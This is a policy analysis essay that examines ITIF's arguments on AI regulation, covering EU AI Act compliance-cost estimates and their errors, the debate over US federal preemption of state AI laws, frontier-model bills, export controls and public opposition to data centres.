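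That is still a heavy burden. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that the maximum would be a "truly exceptional case", since most of the companies concerned already have quality management systems. Mueller replied that the Act would then protect established companies from new ones. This is his best argument. Renda and colleagues partly agreed, writing that the initial expense might deter newcomers from developing high-risk systems.

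Voss (2022) soon overstated the number in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, telling fellow members of the European Parliament that a quality management system costs "at least €400,000". Mueller had written "up to" that amount. Voss made a better point about wages. The study assumed €32 an hour, which industry had called too low, and people who understand both AI and compliance are expensive.

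Mueller also wrongly attributed the figures to the Commission's own impact assessment, when they came from the study that supported it. Haataja and Bryson made this criticism in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, a separate analysis of what the Act would cost individual organisations. They noted that the Commission had left some of the study's cost categories out of its assessment. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), one of these was quality management, which Commission staff thought it would be "misleading" to include because most AI companies already had such systems. Mueller said that his figure included quality management. The €400,000 figure does, but the €31 billion comes entirely from the five basic requirements, which do not include it.

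### A definition that covered spreadsheets

In December 2021 the Center made a stronger argument. In *More Than Meets The AI*, Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) argued that the draft defined AI so broadly that it covered most software. The Commission's list of AI techniques included logic-based and statistical approaches, so even a basic linear regression would count. They imagined a school that uses an Excel macro to check whether an applicant's postcode lies in its catchment area. Because the macro helps decide who gets a place, the school would need a risk management system, detailed technical documentation and a conformity assessment for a spreadsheet macro. Another of their examples, a tool that helps bank staff find a caller's files, is less convincing, since finding a file doesn't decide who gets a loan.

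The objection was sound, and lawmakers dealt with much of it. The definition in the adopted Act has no list of techniques. It covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, and the preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people, as the school's macro does. Lawmakers also added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Mueller and CEPS were therefore arguing about the cost of a law with a different scope from the one now in force.

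### Delay, and later estimates

The EU has postponed the Act's high-risk rules, so most companies have yet to feel their effects. Companies need technical standards to know how to comply, and Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Commission warned that the lack of standards could significantly raise compliance costs, and proposed changes to the Act as part of its digital omnibus package. Lawmakers adopted the changes in mid-2026. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as education and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

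The omnibus proposal also offered relief from the quality management costs behind the €400,000 figure. The law firm Taylor Wessing wrote that it would let small and medium-sized firms use simplified rules that the Act had reserved for microenterprises. The first harmonised standard for high-risk systems, published in October 2026, also concerns quality management. In the legal commentary *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a critic of the Act, called the omnibus changes more cosmetic than real and complained that Brussels had only bought time.

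Because of the delay, the five years covered by Mueller's estimate ended before any company had to comply with the high-risk rules. Renda and colleagues had expected the law to take effect in 2022, so their timetable was also wrong. Companies may still face the costs a few years later than predicted.

*€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026) gives a newer estimate of €3.3 billion a year for complying with the Act. Bonefeld-Dahl is director general of DIGITALEUROPE, an industry body for technology companies. The estimate is less than a third of the €10.9 billion that Mueller predicted for 2025 alone, and more than twice the €1.5 billion that Renda and colleagues predicted for the same year with certification. It also equals Renda and colleagues' highest estimate of the worldwide cost of high-risk compliance in 2025. This may be a coincidence, since Bonefeld-Dahl cites a DIGITALEUROPE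 brief for the figure.

The article's headline still uses €31 billion, and its text repeats the 40 percent loss of profits and the 20 percent fall in investment without naming Mueller. Bonefeld-Dahl gives an initial cost of €320,000 to €600,000 for a firm with 50 workers. For the lower figure, Bonefeld-Dahl cites the 2021 study, where it is roughly the top of the range for a firm of that size. The upper figure relies on German AI Association figures that include €300,000 of annual operating costs, which are not initial costs.

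Bonefeld-Dahl's examples are more useful than the totals. Animals kept setting off the safety light barriers at one manufacturer's plant and stopping production at night. The company developed an AI camera to tell animals from people, but abandoned the project after looking at what the Act would require. ITIF says nobody counts this kind of loss. But a camera that mistakes a worker for an animal could leave a dangerous machine running, so testing it before use is reasonable.

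Nobody can yet have measured what the high-risk duties cost, because no company has had to carry them out. In *Sandboxing the AI Act* (2023), DIGITALEUROPE reported on an early trial with just nine companies and described its numbers as "indicative only". The Center for Data Innovation lists no update of Mueller's estimate among its reports from May 2023 to April 2026. The effect on investment is just as uncertain. Bonefeld-Dahl puts the EU's share of global AI investment at 7.5 percent, whereas Renda and colleagues had assumed 22 percent. If the two figures measure the same thing, Mueller's base was probably too high from the start. But Europe's low share has many possible causes, and the EU had no standard method of measuring AI investment until September 2025.

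The Center has used the GDPR, the EU's older data protection law, as evidence of how European rules affect other countries. In ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), Ayesha Bhatti accuses the EU of "regulatory imperialism" in poorer countries. The Brussels Effect is the spread of EU rules to countries that want access to the EU's market. Bhatti's argument about costs concerns laws modelled on the GDPR. Bhatti wants poorer countries to find alternatives before they copy the AI Act as well. The argument resembles ITIF's earlier one about genetically modified crops.

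Bhatti (2025), in *Europe Writes the Rules and the World Pays the Price*, described these countries' choice as "comply or be shut out". That is a fair description for companies that export to Europe. But a Kenyan firm that sells only in Kenya has to follow European-style rules only if Kenya's parliament adopts them, and "imperialism" is a strong word for a law that a parliament chose to copy, even under commercial pressure. Bhatti's argument about competition is stronger, because compliance is a heavier burden for small local firms, as it is for European start-ups, than for large Western rivals.

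## What ITIF asks of US lawmakers

The United States has no counterpart to the EU AI Act, so ITIF can try to shape American law before Congress writes it. ITIF's *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation* (2023) applied the innovation principle to drafting bills, advising lawmakers to enforce existing rules, regulate sectors instead of technologies, and regulate performance instead of process. A health regulator following this advice might set the accuracy a diagnostic system must reach and let the developer decide how to reach it. ITIF also warned against "AI myopia", the habit of treating a general problem as an AI problem.

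A year later, in *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns*, Omaar and Castro (2024) sorted 28 common worries about AI by whether each was legitimate, whether it needed new regulation now, and whether that regulation had to be specific to AI. They wanted new regulation for ten worries, and AI-specific regulation for only four.

| Recommended response | Number of concerns | Examples |
|---|---|---|
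| AI-specific regulation | 4 | Government surveillance, fraud |
| General regulation | 6 | Data breaches, election deepfakes |
| AI-specific policy without regulation | 8 | Superintelligence, cyberattacks |
| General policy without regulation | 5 | Displaced white-collar workers |
| Nothing new | 5 | Mass unemployment, unhealthy attachment to AI |

To address data breaches, Omaar and Castro recommend that Congress require companies of all kinds to publish their security policies, and that it replace the 50 states' differing breach-notification laws with a federal one. They accept that breaches involving AI are a real concern, since people tell chatbots about their health and finances, and in March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. But the United States had nearly 1,800 data breaches in 2022, and they argue that AI did not create the underlying risk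 or make it worse, so a law about AI breaches would miss most of the problem.

On government surveillance, Omaar and Castro want the Justice Department to issue guidelines on when police need a warrant to use AI, and federal officials to review new AI products for law enforcement before police use them. ITIF usually opposes such prior approval but evidently accepts it for products sold to police.

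The sorting is a useful check on badly aimed bills, but it works less well when AI makes an old harm much easier to commit. Cyberattacks are an old problem, and in 2024 Omaar and Castro wanted no new regulation for them. In August 2026, according to ITIF's *News Room*, Castro said that advanced models now let people without many skills launch sophisticated attacks, which used to require a sophisticated adversary.

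### Fifty rulebooks

ITIF's main demand is federal preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same matter. *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong* (Castro 2025) answers 15 questions about it. Castro argues that because developers distribute the same model nationally, one state's design rules affect people everywhere else. He compares AI to aviation, where nobody wants a plane to face different rules in each state it flies over. He adds ITIF's usual point that compliance is hardest on small firms. His best example is that one state could try to dictate how chatbots everywhere discuss abortion or race, and another could demand the opposite.

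Castro would let states keep their general laws against discrimination and fraud, which apply whether a company makes its decisions with "AI, Excel, or a dartboard". He would also let them regulate how AI is used, for example by schools or the police, but not how it is developed. He compares this to bicycles, where states make cyclists wear helmets but don't regulate how manufacturers build the bicycles.

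But elsewhere in the same article, he says that states should rely on technology-neutral protections rather than AI-specific ones. A state law on AI in hiring would pass the first test because it regulates a use of AI, but fail the second because it is specific to AI. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, is clearer. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it would leave generally applicable state laws in place and would not apply after deployment. State laws on companion chatbots would remain, but several that impose duties on developers might not.

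The best argument for state laws is that Congress has not acted. Branch (2025) made this argument to a House committee in *From Principles to Policy*, on behalf of the consumer group Public Citizen. Branch said that states had legislated on deepfakes, automated hiring and biometric surveillance because their residents were already suffering harm, and that preemption would remove these protections and put nothing in their place. Branch wants federal law to set minimum protections that states can add to. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws.

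Congress has done little since then to prove Branch wrong. In September 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) called consensus on federal AI regulation "almost unimaginable this year". Later that month, *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only step Congress could plausibly take before the midterm elections was a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs.

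Castro replies that Congress won't compromise while campaigners can take their bills to states that already agree with them, and that preemption would force everyone to negotiate in Washington. In the meantime, he says, existing laws cover many of the real harms, and Congress has passed at least one new law, the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images shared without consent.

The point about existing laws is fair, but the one about incentives is weak. AI companies want a federal law in large part because of state laws, and if Congress struck those down first, the companies would have less reason to make concessions. Lawmakers also negotiated in 2026 without preemption in place. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote a draft that offered preemption as part of a bargain.

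Castro's comparisons have a similar problem. Aviation, food labelling, trucking and bicycles all have federal safety rules. The Consumer Product Safety Commission sets standards for bicycle brakes and reflectors. States can leave bicycle design alone because the federal government regulates it.

Other critics doubt that the 50 rulebooks will ever exist. In *Congress needs an AI framework now*, Knapp (2026) argues that states are converging on a common standard, since Illinois based its law for AI developers on those of California and New York. Knapp works for the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for state and federal safety laws. The argument is convincing for the most advanced models and less so for everything else. Knapp also mentions New York's law on AI-generated performers in advertisements, the first of its kind in the country, and a patchwork starts when one state passes a law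 that the others lack.

### The White House and frontier models

ITIF has welcomed both of the Trump administration's main moves towards preemption. Its Center for Data Innovation said that an executive order of December 2025 sent "the right message" on fragmented state laws. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) explains that the order directs the commerce secretary to set out when states with restrictive AI laws may lose certain federal broadband funds. The order also directs White House advisers to draft a preemption bill, with exceptions for child safety, data centre infrastructure and state procurement. The threat to broadband money is hard to reconcile with Castro's argument a month earlier that preemption would produce a real debate in Congress.

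ITIF's *White House Gives Congress the Right Blueprint for AI Policy* (2026) praised the National Policy Framework for AI, which the White House published in March 2026. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the framework opposed any new federal body to write rules for AI and preferred oversight by the agencies that already regulate each sector. That is close to ITIF's own principle of regulating sectors.

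The principle makes sense for a system that reads X-rays, because a health regulator knows what a misread X-ray can do. But a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems, doesn't belong to any one sector. If someone uses it to attack a hospital's network, the health regulator has no authority over the company that trained it.

Several bills are meant to close that gap. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, from Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to submit their most advanced models for testing before deployment. ITIF opposed this kind of prior approval in 2019.

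The draft by Obernolte and Trahan, which they later developed into the FRONTIER Act, is harder for ITIF to support or oppose outright. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers would have to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in property damage. A licensed outside organisation would have to check large developers twice a year, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft would give ITIF the preemption it wants, for three years, in exchange for rules that regulate a technology and a process.

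The administration has moved further on testing than its March framework suggested. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a June 2026 executive order that set up voluntary pre-release testing of frontier models, and a proposal from Senator Mark Warner to make access mandatory. Castro's published requests are for money and institutions. In the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), he calls for more federal investment in AI safety research and for support for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

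In that November article Castro describes two possible coalitions. The first would unite progressives such as Bernie Sanders, whose bill to ban superintelligence ITIF opposes, with populists such as Steve Bannon. Castro expects it to favour pauses in AI development, moratoriums on data centres and heavy taxes on AI companies, though he grants that some of its proposals may address legitimate concerns. The second would unite pragmatists in both parties behind faster adoption, with "sensible safeguards".

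The description of the first coalition is fair enough, but the choice is too narrow. The FRONTIER Act, which has a Republican and a Democratic sponsor, would put real obligations on developers without pausing anything. A member of Congress could support it and also want everything on Castro's second list.

Politico published a draft AI bill by Anthropic in October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it arguably made a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic promised to revise the draft, under which the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. That rule puts the burden of proof on the government, as the innovation principle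 does, so the draft would have been an interesting test of ITIF's views. ITIF appears not to have taken a position. Its *Artificial Intelligence* page lists ten publications from 13 October to 16 November, none about the draft.

### Where ITIF wants more government

Castro complains that the debate over AI is mostly about how much to restrain it. He wants Congress to pay for research that uses AI, remove barriers to experiments, and speed up adoption in health care, education and transport. He thinks retraining and a stronger safety net for workers "have a role" but are mainly protective. He also wants the government to help businesses redesign jobs and adopt new technology, for example through a national robotics strategy.

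ITIF's request for better labour statistics is among its most useful. In November 2026 it urged federal agencies to collect more data on AI, link companies' adoption of it to what happens to their workers, and make more use of private-sector records. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* sets out a similar proposal for better federal data, better forecasts for exposed occupations and more disclosure when AI is a substantial factor in mass layoffs. Such data would let economists test both ITIF's confidence about jobs and Amodei's warnings.

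ITIF wants the United States to compete hard with China but doubts that broad export controls help. In November 2026, after an alleged Chinese espionage operation disrupted the chipmaker Nvidia, an ITIF donor, some people called for tighter limits on AI chip exports. ITIF responded that sweeping restrictions could weaken American chip companies and help their Chinese competitors, and it favored targeted enforcement instead. In July it had proposed a new bloc of countries to coordinate export controls and investment screening, because unilateral US controls may only hurt American firms.

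This is hard to reconcile with Castro's case against the superintelligence ban, which assumed that China would continue if the United States stopped. If Chinese progress makes it dangerous for Americans to slow down, slowing China would allow more time for safety work. ITIF can reply that controls won't slow China for long because Chinese chipmakers will supply the missing chips. That depends on how soon they can match American chips, and a delay of a few years could matter a great deal if AI keeps improving at its present pace.

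### Data centres

ITIF also wants the country to build more data centres, but its own polling found that they are unpopular. Public First, a consulting group, surveyed 2,007 US adults online for ITIF from 8 to 12 August 2026 and weighted the results to represent the adult population. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports that 26 percent would support a new data centre in their community and 46 percent would oppose it. Data centres were the least popular of ten kinds of development; by comparison, 35 percent supported a power plant and 33 percent opposed one. When Public First asked about nearby land with no other viable use, 49 percent preferred to leave it empty and 33 percent preferred a data centre.

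Americans supported data centres for online banking, video streaming and photo storage by 42 to 24 percent, but opposed those for training AI models by 33 to 31. (ITIF's text wrongly calls the 42 percent a majority.) Seb Wride of Public First concluded that the opposition reflects growing concern about AI in general, not only about water and energy. Still, the slides in Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) list strain on resources as the top worry and include the line "a pause is popular too".

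Opposition may be higher than ITIF's headline number. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* put it at 61 percent in a survey of 1,320 adult citizens in June and July, up 12 points in four months. The 28 percent in ITIF's poll who took neither side may explain part of the difference. Annenberg also found that 68 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

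Castro responded to the poll by comparing data centres to the highways that made cars useful. In the same poll, 48 percent of respondents supported a new road or highway near them and 18 percent opposed it, perhaps because people expect to drive on it. ITIF takes the complaints about cost seriously. It wants operators to pay their fair share of electricity costs and states to adopt a common method for judging which projects deserve public incentives.

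In October 2026 ITIF estimated the cost of the opposition, writing that $260 billion in cancelled investment that year could mean the loss of more than 2 million jobs and $294 billion in economic activity. The investment figure is plausible in size. Fortune (2026) reported that the research firm Data Center Watch had counted at least 75 projects, worth more than $130 billion, that developers delayed or cancelled in the first three months of the year. But a delayed project may still go ahead, and a developer who gives up on one county may build in another.

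The number of jobs is much harder to believe as a permanent loss. ITIF's summary gives the totals without the method. At Data Center Watch's average of about $1.7 billion per project, $260 billion would pay for roughly 150 projects, so each would have to account for

2,000,000 ÷ 150 ≈ 13,300 jobs

Large data centres often promise only dozens to a few hundred permanent jobs, according to Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*. At 300 each, 150 projects would permanently employ 45,000 people. Nearly all of ITIF's 2 million jobs must therefore be temporary construction jobs, jobs at suppliers, or jobs that depend on what those workers spend. Such estimates usually count a year of work as a job and assume that the workers would otherwise have been idle. If ITIF's does the same, an electrician who spends two years on a data centre counts twice, even if plenty of other work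 was available.

### Influence

ITIF gets attention from journalists and lawmakers in Washington, but this doesn't show that they do what it asks. Politico, GovTech and Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans' least favored development, poll finds* (2026) covered the August poll, and Castro discussed data centres on CNBC in September. Atkinson addressed a Senate forum in 2023.

The administration's agreement with ITIF on preemption is poor evidence of ITIF's influence because so many others wanted the same thing. The James Madison Institute, another think tank, wrote that the innovation section of the March framework was essentially what free-market advocates had "been pushing for years". Large technology companies were also pushing for this, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted, and they have far more money than ITIF, whose whole budget is about $7 million a year. Branch puts political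 spending by large technology and electronics companies at more than $764 million in 2024 and 2025, nearly half of it from Musk. Showing that ITIF changed the policy would require a draft that changed after its advice, or an official who credits it.

Congress has been less receptive. It kept preemption out of the 2025 defence bill after the Senate's 99 to 1 vote, and by late September 2026 it still had not passed preemption. That month the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act, which deals with the electricity costs of data centres. In line with the warning against AI myopia, ITIF's Center for Data Innovation responded that the act should cover all large users of electricity.
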